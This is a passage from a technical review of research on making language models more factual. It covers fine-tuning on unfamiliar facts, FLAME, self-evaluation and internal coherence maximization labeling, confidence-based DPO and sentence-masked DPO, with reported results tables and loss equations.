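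The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes they did clear harm. A linear fit to the results gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

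where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half the data is unknown, learning that half costs about 4 percentage points. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. Accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6 percent at the best stopping point and 55.8 percent after full training.

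Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. When half the data was unknown and the labels were the true answers, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. When the unknown questions were labeled "I don't know" instead, the model chose to answer a little over half of the questions, and its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 percent.

These results support Lin and colleagues only in part. Gekhman and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on one model, and left DPO to future work. Unknown facts also did little harm early in the PaLM experiment, and the pilot's training may have been just as short. If it followed the schedule that Lin and colleagues give for their supervised training (500 steps of 32 examples), the model saw each biography about three times. Unknown facts could account for the 2-point difference between the pilot's two supervised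 models, but the 12-point drop under DPO seems to need a further explanation.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can learn what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually get without learning the right answer to each one. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions selected so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions then moved towards B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the correct letter. If biographies of unfamiliar people are always full of specific details, the same process would teach a model to produce specific details about anyone. This fits the pilot well, because the model kept most of its correct claims and added many false ones.

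Kang and colleagues ran a similar comparison to FLAME's on biographies. They trained two reward models that differed only in whether the training biographies came from Llama-2-7B or GPT-3.5. FActScore labelled both sets, adding 2 points for each correct claim and subtracting 3 for each wrong one. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text greatly overrated answers about unfamiliar people. They then used each reward model to train a Llama-2-7B policy by reinforcement learning. Precision was 0.64 with the reward model trained on Llama's own samples, 0.53 with the other, and 0.47 with supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of film and book plots, the figures were 0.80, 0.54 and 0.45.

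Later experiments confirm that new facts do damage but point to different causes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented people to control exactly what the model knew. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B some of these people's birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When all the training facts of one kind, such as universities, were new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half. Its accuracy on unrelated questions about the real world fell too. The damage was much milder when the new facts were mixed with known ones of the same kind. Retrieval-written biographies usually contain such a mix, so this result suggests they should be less harmful than a set of purely new facts.

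Dang and colleagues traced the errors to weaker attention to the person's name in the question, and found that a small amount of known data late in training largely fixed the problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model knew about earlier ones, and that mixing in old data only partly helped.

The strongest challenge to the idea of a learned habit comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the original effect with newer models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points. They then taught that model to place invented cities in real countries. Some cities had plausible names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. Both kinds were equally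 new, so a general habit of answering without knowledge should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But with a million new facts, plausible names lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points, while random codes lowered it by at most 4.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts. The results with random codes don't entirely rule out a habit, since one learned on strings that look nothing like city names might not carry over to real cities. Their experiment also measures the loss of known facts, and the FLAME pilot shows little of that. Interference may better explain forgetting, while Kang and colleagues' mechanism may better explain the extra false claims.

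### Pairs from two different writers

The second set of pairs also differed from the first because its preferred answers came from a model with different text in its prompt, so the policy probably would not have written many of them from memory. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) found that DPO works better when the policy has written both answers. They also showed that as the rejected answer becomes less likely than the preferred one, the loss pushes ever harder against the rejected answer. Training then mostly suppresses rejected answers, which leads to likelihood displacement. In the pilot, the rejected answers were the model's own biographies, so training could have pushed the model away from much of what it normally wrote.

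Research on models that describe images is consistent with this result. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), DPO can't teach a model a preferred answer if the starting model gives that answer almost no probability. DPO only rescales the starting model's probabilities, so a probability near zero stays near zero. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) adds that a model's most common false statements remain common after training on answers from other sources.

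This second explanation may apply less to FLAME, because Lin and colleagues compare the bad DPO result with the model already fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval. If DPO started from that model, the preferred answers were no longer so unlikely. The pilot can't separate the two explanations, since it has no run in which FActScore chose between two answers written with retrieval. Under either explanation, it is safer to let the policy write the answers and use outside knowledge only to judge them.

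### The method for general prompts

Lin and colleagues then applied this lesson to a general assistant built on Llama-2-70B. Many prompts to an assistant, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, have no factual answer to check, so the method first uses a fine-tuned model to identify prompts that need factual knowledge from Wikipedia. The model classed 1,013 of the 3,200 prompts in the supervised training data as factual. For each of these, the researchers replaced the human-written answer with ten answers sampled from the base model, and they kept the human answers for the rest.

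For preference training, the fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts and graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction. Pairing the best- and worst-graded answers to a prompt gave about 18,500 helpfulness pairs. For factual prompts, a second program estimated the factual precision of the same answers from ten retrieved passages, and the answers with the highest and lowest precision formed a factuality pair. Lin and colleagues dropped the pair if the two answers' helpfulness grades differed by more than 0.5, which avoids teaching the model to prefer an accurate but unhelpful answer. This left between 3,300 and 4,200 factuality pairs, depending on the starting model. Training drew equally on the helpfulness and factuality pairs.

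The factuality score only roughly matched human judgment. On answers that people had checked for errors, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking. If there were no ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about two in three pairs of answers. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

### Helpfulness against accuracy

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two models' answers to each of 805 instructions. The win rates below are against the model trained in the standard way, with only human answers and helpfulness pairs. That model scores 50 by definition. The last column covers the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that the classifier marked as factual.

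| Llama-2-70B | AlpacaEval win rate | Biographies: FActScore | Correct | Wrong | Factual AlpacaEval prompts: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human answers in supervised training** | | | | | |
| No preference training | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.6 |
| Factuality pairs | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 48.2 |
| Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 45.0 |
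| **Model's own answers for factual prompts** | | | | | |
| No preference training | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 41.4 |
| Helpfulness pairs | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| Both (full FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| **Llama-2-70B-Chat** | 66.2 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 39.3 |

On biographies, the two kinds of pairs had opposing effects. Helpfulness pairs added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, while factuality pairs alone removed some of both, with a win rate 9 points lower. Training on both kept the win rate and returned precision to 44.9, about its level before preference training, though each biography still had 3.5 more wrong claims than before. The conflict was weaker on general factual prompts, where helpfulness pairs alone raised precision by 3 points.

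Full FLAME beat the standard recipe by 5.6 points on biographies, but 4 of those points came from the change to supervised training and only 1.6 from the factuality pairs. The pairs helped more on the general factual prompts, where they contributed 4.8 of the 7.1 points gained. The model trained with full FLAME still made slightly more wrong claims per biography than the ordinary supervised model (28.5 against 26.8). The base model, with no further training and five example biographies in its prompt, was the most precise at 53.1, though it gave only 15.3 correct claims per biography.

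With 805 prompts, the sampling error on a win rate is nearly 2 points, so the differences between 50 and 51.7 mean little. A high win rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat had the highest win rate and the lowest biography score in the table. The factuality results have a weakness too, because FActScore and the program that ranked the training answers both rely on Wikipedia and on similar small verifiers. Lin and colleagues note that nobody had carefully validated FActScore outside biographies, so the last column is less certain. Other researchers tried to reproduce FLAME in 2026.

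Answer length follows a similar pattern. Training the ordinary supervised model on helpfulness pairs made its AlpacaEval answers 64 percent longer and its biographies 22 percent longer. Factuality pairs alone shortened biographies by about 5 percent but lengthened AlpacaEval answers by 29 percent. With both kinds, AlpacaEval answers were as long as with helpfulness pairs alone, and biographies were 7 percent shorter.

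The model trained in the standard way listed ten detailed, mostly biographical points about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, and made many errors. The FLAME model wrote less about her but still dated the film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964, five years too early. Accuracy hardly changed on two standard short-answer tests, falling from 69.3 to 69.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 59.3 to 58.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

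### Which choices mattered

The rule for choosing pairs made little difference. Lin and colleagues tried using every pair of answers whose factuality scores differed by at least 0.2, which raised the number of factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126. They also tried choosing pairs by a combined score, the helpfulness grade plus five times the factuality score, which gave 6,340 pairs. Biography precision stayed between 44.9 and 45.1 in all three versions. The win rate fell slightly, from 51.7 with the original rule to 50.7 with the first alternative and 50.1 with the second.

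Separating factual prompts from the others mattered more. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from all prompts, biography precision rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate fell from 51.7 to 46.8. The classifier helped even though it made some odd choices, such as marking a request to solve a cubic equation as factual, although Wikipedia passages are a poor check on algebra.

Applying the same idea to single sentences made the model less accurate. An answer may open with "Of course", which is neither true nor false, so Lin and colleagues had the model skip sentences that it judged not to need checking. Biography precision fell to 42.9, almost back to the 42.3 of helpfulness pairs alone, and wrong claims rose from 30.3 to 36.8. The model had also skipped factual claims. In an answer about the Commodore 64 home computer, it correctly skipped "Of course" but also skipped the statement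 that the Commodore 128 was its successor.

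## Models that label their own claims: self-evaluation and mutual consistency

FLAME's model had to decide which of its own sentences needed checking, and it skipped some factual ones. Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent AI Lab, gave a model the harder job of deciding which of its claims were true. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label thousands of statements together, choosing labels that were consistent with one another. Neither method uses outside sources while labeling, so both work only if the model already assigns higher confidence to true statements than to false ones.

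### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A model often gets a fact wrong in one sample and right in another. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that it might therefore recognise an error it had just made. In their biography experiment, Llama-1-7B or Llama-2-7B wrote 30 answers to each prompt, and GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims and turned every claim into a question, as in the Stanford experiment. The Llama model then saw the question with the claim as a "proposed answer" and had to choose between "A. True" and "B. False". The probability it gave to "True" became the claim's score, and the average over all claims became the answer's score:

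$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} p(\text{True} \mid q_a, a)$$

Here $q_a$ is the question made from claim $a$. Because the prompt includes the claim itself, a model that has learned that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello can give a lower score to a biography that says he plays the flute. The Stanford score could not do this.

For Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues labelled the top half of the 30 answers preferred and the bottom half rejected. For the weaker Llama-1, they labelled only the top 30 percent preferred and the rest rejected. Pairing every preferred answer with every rejected one gives 225 pairs per prompt for Llama-2 and 189 for Llama-1, minus ties. The training set covered only 50 people, so Llama-2 learned from at most 11,250 biography pairs. They also trained on 41 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and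 tested on 735 others.

### A judge trained on known answers

In early tests, the models were overconfident when judging their own claims, so Zhang and colleagues added a tuning step. They took 82,362 questions with known answers from Wikipedia and the BIG-bench task collection, and had the model answer each one 30 times. A small language model checked these answers against the known ones. The researchers then used about 2.5 million examples to train a copy of Llama to prefer "True" after a correct answer and "False" after an incorrect one.

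The judge learned from an answer key, so their claim that the whole framework needs no external knowledge holds only for scoring new answers. The results below show how much this matters. The "agreement" rows are their rerun of the Stanford method with maximum confidence.

| Model and source of the labels | TruthfulQA: true and informative (%) | Biographies: FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
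|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-1-7B** | | | | |
| No preference training | 26.90 | 30.72 | 7.70 | 16.92 |
| Agreement between samples | – | 30.92 | 10.98 | 21.33 |
| Self-evaluation, untuned judge | 41.51 | 31.33 | 6.21 | 13.19 |
| Self-evaluation, tuned judge | 45.75 | 38.28 | 8.54 | 13.49 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | |
| No preference training | 39.04 | 40.54 | 8.84 | 12.65 |
| Agreement between samples | – | 42.71 | 12.64 | 16.16 |
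| Self-evaluation, untuned judge | 41.10 | 42.73 | 8.46 | 11.17 |
| Self-evaluation, tuned judge | 53.42 | 46.50 | 12.12 | 14.44 |

On biographies, the untuned judge did no better than agreement between samples. Self-evaluation's advantage, 4 points of precision for Llama-2 and 7 for Llama-1, came from tuning the judge on known answers. Agreement might have done better with more data. Zhang and colleagues suggest its results were weak partly because they trained on biographies of far fewer people than the Stanford group did. The test set had only 100 people, so small gaps mean little.

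Precision sometimes rose even when the number of errors did too. With the tuned judge, Llama-2 wrote 1.8 more wrong claims per biography than before training, but also 3.3 more correct ones. With the untuned judge, Llama-2's share of true answers on TruthfulQA fell from 50.4 to 44.5 percent, and the combined score rose only because more of the answers were informative.

Training with the tuned judge raised Llama-2's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 28.9 to 44.1 percent, but training with the untuned judge also raised it to 43.2 percent. The judges themselves differed much more in accuracy. On a slightly larger set of questions, the tuned judge picked the right option 44.0 percent of the time and the untuned one 32.6 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice with the true-or-false format, which the trained models also used at test time.

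Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing, to measure how well the judges rank answers. Tuning raised the Llama-2 judge's score from 0.80 to 0.85 on everyday common sense, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the broad knowledge test MMLU, from 0.53 to 0.60 on medical exam questions, and from 0.51 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A small model could thus judge its own answers fairly well on ordinary knowledge, but hardly at all on medicine and misconceptions.

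### Labeling a whole dataset together

Self-evaluation scores each claim separately. Wen and colleagues developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which labels many examples jointly. It requires a pretrained model and a list of unlabeled examples. An example can be a question with a proposed answer, to be labeled true or false. It can also be two replies to a user with the claim that the first is better. Labeling that claim true or false turns the replies into a preference pair.

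ICM looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j).$$

The first sum measures mutual predictability. For each example $x_i$, the model assigns a probability to the label $y_i$ given all the other labeled examples. The sum is high if the labels all seem to follow one rule that the model can infer. The second sum counts contradictions, where $c$ is 1 if two labels can't both hold and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues used only very general rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct, or that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The weight $\alpha$ was usually 50.

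They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds invented probabilities to their example. For simplicity, the model gives all four labels in a row the same probability.

| Labels for 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability term | Contradiction term | Score |
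|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | −4 | −14.3 |

The third set of labels mixes two opposite ideas of harmlessness, so each label is hard to predict from the others. The second set is consistent but reversed, and it scores lower only because the model already associates harmlessness with honesty. The last set scores highest despite its two contradictions, because labels are very easy to predict when every claim is marked true, and each contradiction subtracts only 2 points (the double sum counts each one twice). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

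Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step, starting with eight randomly labeled examples. In each round, it picks an example, favouring those that share a logical rule with examples it has already labeled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the other labeled examples. If this causes a contradiction, the program tries every consistent combination of labels for the two conflicting examples and selects the one with the best score. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and drops to about 1 after several thousand rounds. Accepting an occasional fall in $U$ helps the search move away from a poor set of labels. The program can return to an example and change its label, and it needed two to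 four rounds per label on average.

### Results on truth, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels and measured how often the trained models labeled new examples correctly. They used the 8B model for mathematics and the 70B model for the other tasks.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
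| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Training on ICM's labels came within about a point of training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and mathematics. Before training, the same base models scored about 60 and 48 percent respectively, even with a highly optimised prompt that makes a pretrained model act as an assistant. On Alpaca, ICM's labels beat human labels, but each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. The result shows an advantage over hasty human labels, but careful ones might have done better.

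Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings on another model with separate code. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors produced clearly worse models. ICM's errors seem to do less damage because they fit the model's existing predictions.

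Removing the contradiction rules made only a moderate difference on TruthfulQA, but it ruined the results on Alpaca because the search nearly always gave every example the same label. In a test with Llama 8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong.

These numbers measure how well a model recognises true statements. None of the three experiments trained a model to write truer answers, which would take a further step, such as building pairs from the labels or training a reward model on them.

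### A reward model without human labels

Wen and colleagues took that step with Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 5,000 pairs of answers and used ICM to label which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so they modified ICM. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, had it relabel the one left out, and repeated this for every part. With the resulting labels, they trained a reward model and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels.

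The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety prompts and worse on mathematics and code. The grader was Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so the similar averages are evidence that another model rated the answers about equally overall, but they don't show whether the answers were true.

The results for the reward models themselves are less favourable. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, ICM's average accuracy with 5,000 pairs was 69 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. This was slightly better than training on 5,000 human labels for Haiku, but worse for Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, one of them mathematical, most reward models were close to random guessing, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66 percent.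 When only 512 human labels were available, ICM beat training on them by 15 percent for Haiku and 6 percent for Sonnet.

The first version of the work made a stronger claim. Anthropic's summary of it describes a Haiku-based reward model that beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, and an assistant that another Claude model preferred. The revised results suggest that this advantage doesn't extend to stronger models when good human labels are plentiful, at least on mathematics and code.

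### When the model has a different concept in mind

ICM can find a concept only if the model already has it and connects it with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. The "correct" label favoured that poem, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered.

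That failure is easy to notice, because the labels are useless. It is more worrying when the model finds a coherent concept close to truth, such as what a confident expert would say. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets hide this risk. In many of them, no other feature stands out more than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every example has a clear answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods that use no labels or labels only for easy examples. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

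Imbalance is not a problem for preference pairs if the dataset includes each pair in both orders, because exactly half of the statements "A is better than B" are then true. But length, tone and fluency vary between any two answers, and any of them could stand out more than accuracy. Many pairs of long answers also have no clear winner.

It is unclear how much of ICM's success depends on its search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM were useful. One such method labels the examples with a short prompt, puts those labels into the next prompt and repeats. It uses much less compute than ICM, and its labels are often about as accurate.

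*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the similarity. It treats ICM, repeated labeling of this kind, and debate between models as ways of maximising the same quantity, the joint probability that a model gives to all its answers. According to the paper's main theorem, this works if the model's initial probabilities are a good approximation of the process that generated the real data. For factual questions, that roughly means the model must already give true answers a higher probability than false ones.

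### Do models know when they are right?

The case that models can judge their own answers began with Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which introduced the true-or-false question that Zhang and colleagues later used. The larger models of that time were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They judged an answer more accurately if they first saw several of their other samples. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

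Training a model to be an assistant can weaken this link between confidence and accuracy. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) compares base models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions, looking at wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly in a plain prompt. In one test, about 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Simhi and colleagues note that this agrees with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, but their comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

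Preference pairs can still be useful when calibration worsens, as long as the model's confidence ranks the answers in the same order. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used RewardMATH, a test of picking the one correct solution out of ten, to measure this ranking before and after DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing the solution with the most confident final answer gave 27.1 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for random choice. After DPO on randomly chosen pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, accuracy rose slightly to 29.2 percent. Those pairs came from known answers, so training on the model's own confidence could have a different effect.

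Both Zhang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues mostly labeled their data with base models, which avoids the calibration problem at first. A developer who labels new data with the trained assistant would face that problem.

### Confident errors and consistent errors

Poor calibration is only part of the problem. Even if a model ranks answers well on average, it will still prefer any false answers it is very sure of.

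Simhi and colleagues measured how common confident errors are among questions that a model can answer. They selected questions that the model got right in six out of six attempts, then asked them again in two different settings. In one, a child wanted help with a school project, and in the other, a student who only needed to pass a test was answering a friend's questions. Between 10 and 40 percent of the resulting errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The same confident errors turned up in both settings far more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just noise. For Llama on trivia questions, the overlap was 27 percent when certainty was measured by probability, against about 4 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. The larger Gemma 27B's certainty in its errors was equal to Gemma 9B's or slightly higher.

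Self-evaluation may still catch some of these errors, because the model answers correctly when asked plainly, and Zhang and colleagues gave it each claim as a separate question. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty only within the prompts that had caused the mistakes.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is harder to correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's most likely answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters on science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which gives less varied answers than a temperature of 1, so some of these errors might look less consistent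 at a higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues then tested several error-detection methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table shows the range of AUROC values for the two methods closest to those in this section. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
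| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Agreement between samples fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, and in most of the tests it ranked them above correct answers. Self-evaluation's performance dropped less on these errors. It did worse than agreement on ordinary errors but better on self-consistent ones, which is a reason to use both, though scores of 0.53 to 0.75 are still a weak signal.

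*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related group of errors to which the model assigns unusually high confidence. These errors persist even when the model is given evidence against them, so adding a retrieved document to the prompt may not remove them.

### Misconceptions in the training data

Suppose many web pages claim that a black cat brings bad luck and few correct the claim. A model trained on those pages will repeat the superstition in most of its samples, so agreement will be high. If asked whether the statement is true, the model will probably answer yes, because it learned from the same pages. Self-evaluation then labels the answer with the superstition as preferred, and DPO makes that answer more likely.

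ICM has the same weakness. If most of the labels follow popular belief, the model can easily predict "true" for the superstition from the other labels. If it gives that label a probability of 0.9, changing the label to "false" would lower this term of the score by $50 \times (\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1) \approx 110$ points, whereas a contradiction lowers the score by only 2. The contradiction rule prevents "bad luck" and "nothing happens" from both being labeled true, but the search will keep whichever one the model rates as more plausible.

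Zhang and colleagues found this kind of error when they examined 100 false answers that Llama-2 gave to TruthfulQA questions after training with the tuned judge. The most common types included superstitions, such as the one about black cats, and answers that accepted a false premise. Asked what link a fraudulent paper by Andrew Wakefield had confirmed, the model answered that it was between a vaccine and autism. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data is the cause and suggest adding high-quality data labeled by people.

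ICM scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions, probably because the 70B model had learned both the myths and their corrections. Most of the myths are well known, and many pages debunk them. With the smaller 8B model, ICM fell moderately short of training on correct labels, and Zhang and colleagues' 7B judge ranked the same kind of answers barely better than chance. The benchmark's questions might also have been in Llama's training data. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this, but they consider it unlikely to explain the result, partly because the base model did so poorly without ICM. Success on famous myths is little evidence that ICM can catch false beliefs that nobody has publicly corrected.

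A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. They trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a second model as it read the first model's answers. Combining it with a similar classifier on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. The low overlap may partly reflect the larger model's better knowledge. The shared errors are also the most likely to come from misconceptions in training data the models have in common, and a second model wouldn't catch those.

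### Confidence combined with known answers

Du and colleagues avoid the problem by using confidence only after checking the solutions against an answer key. In their method, CRew-DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes 30 solutions to a mathematics problem. The program compares the final answers with the known one, pairs every correct solution with every incorrect one, and keeps the 10 or 15 pairs with the largest difference in confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. A solution marked incorrect therefore cannot become the preferred one, however confident the model is in it.

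Compared with training on randomly chosen pairs, this mainly improved the model as a judge. Its judging accuracy on RewardMATH rose from 27.1 to 36.0 percent, against 29.2 percent with random pairs. Its own accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 71.2 to 75.0 percent, against 73.0 percent with random pairs. That two-point gap is about as large as the sampling error. A second round of training raised RewardMATH accuracy again, to 38.7 percent, but MATH500 accuracy fell back to 71.4 percent.

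When Du and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on correct solutions only, it learned more from those with the lowest confidence than from those with the highest. They suggest this is because the low-confidence solutions are more varied.

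## Repairing noisy pairs: masked sentences, flipped labels and agreement filters

A solution to a mathematics problem usually ends in a single answer that is either right or wrong, but the better of two biographies can contain false sentences, and the worse one can contain true sentences. DPO still raises or lowers the probability of each response as a whole, including these sentences.

Suppose a model writes two four-sentence biographies of Yo-Yo Ma that make these statements:

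| Subject of the sentence | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Paris (true) | Beijing (false) |
| Instrument | Cello (true) | Flute (false) |
| University | Yale (false) | Harvard (true) |
| Start of his Silk Road project | 1998 (true) | 1988 (false) |

The preferred biography is three-quarters true and the rejected one is one-quarter true, so the pair is in the right order. But an answer's log-ratio $h(y)$ is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios, and the loss depends only on the two sums. Its slope therefore has the same size for every sentence $s$ in the pair:

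$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(s)}\right| = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the slope is 0.05 for all eight sentences. Training therefore pushes "Yale" up as strongly as "Paris", and "Harvard" down as strongly as "Beijing".

Plain DPO can still make a model more accurate, because over many pairs false statements appear more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. But if the same false sentence appears in both answers of a pair, DPO raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other. These effects roughly cancel, so the model learns almost nothing about that sentence.

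### Mask-DPO: training on selected sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, left the misleading sentences out of the loss. The method keeps only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one:

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\, s_i \text{ correct}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\, s_j \text{ incorrect}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

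$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_w - M_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $s_{<i}$ is the text before sentence $s_i$. The first sum runs over the preferred answer and the second over the rejected one. In the example, the "Yale" and "Harvard" sentences drop out and the other six stay. A false sentence that appears in both answers now counts only in the rejected one, so its probability falls. FactAlign, a method covered in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), also adds a sentence-level term to its loss.

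A masked sentence remains in the context of the sentences after it. If the preferred biography falsely mentions Yale and then makes a true statement, training makes the true statement more likely after the false one. This could matter in long answers, because *ANAH* (2024), which introduced the dataset behind the method, found that errors accumulate as an answer goes on.

### Where the sentence labels come from

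Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, and an annotator model labelled every sentence. For each question, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of acceptable sentences formed a pair.

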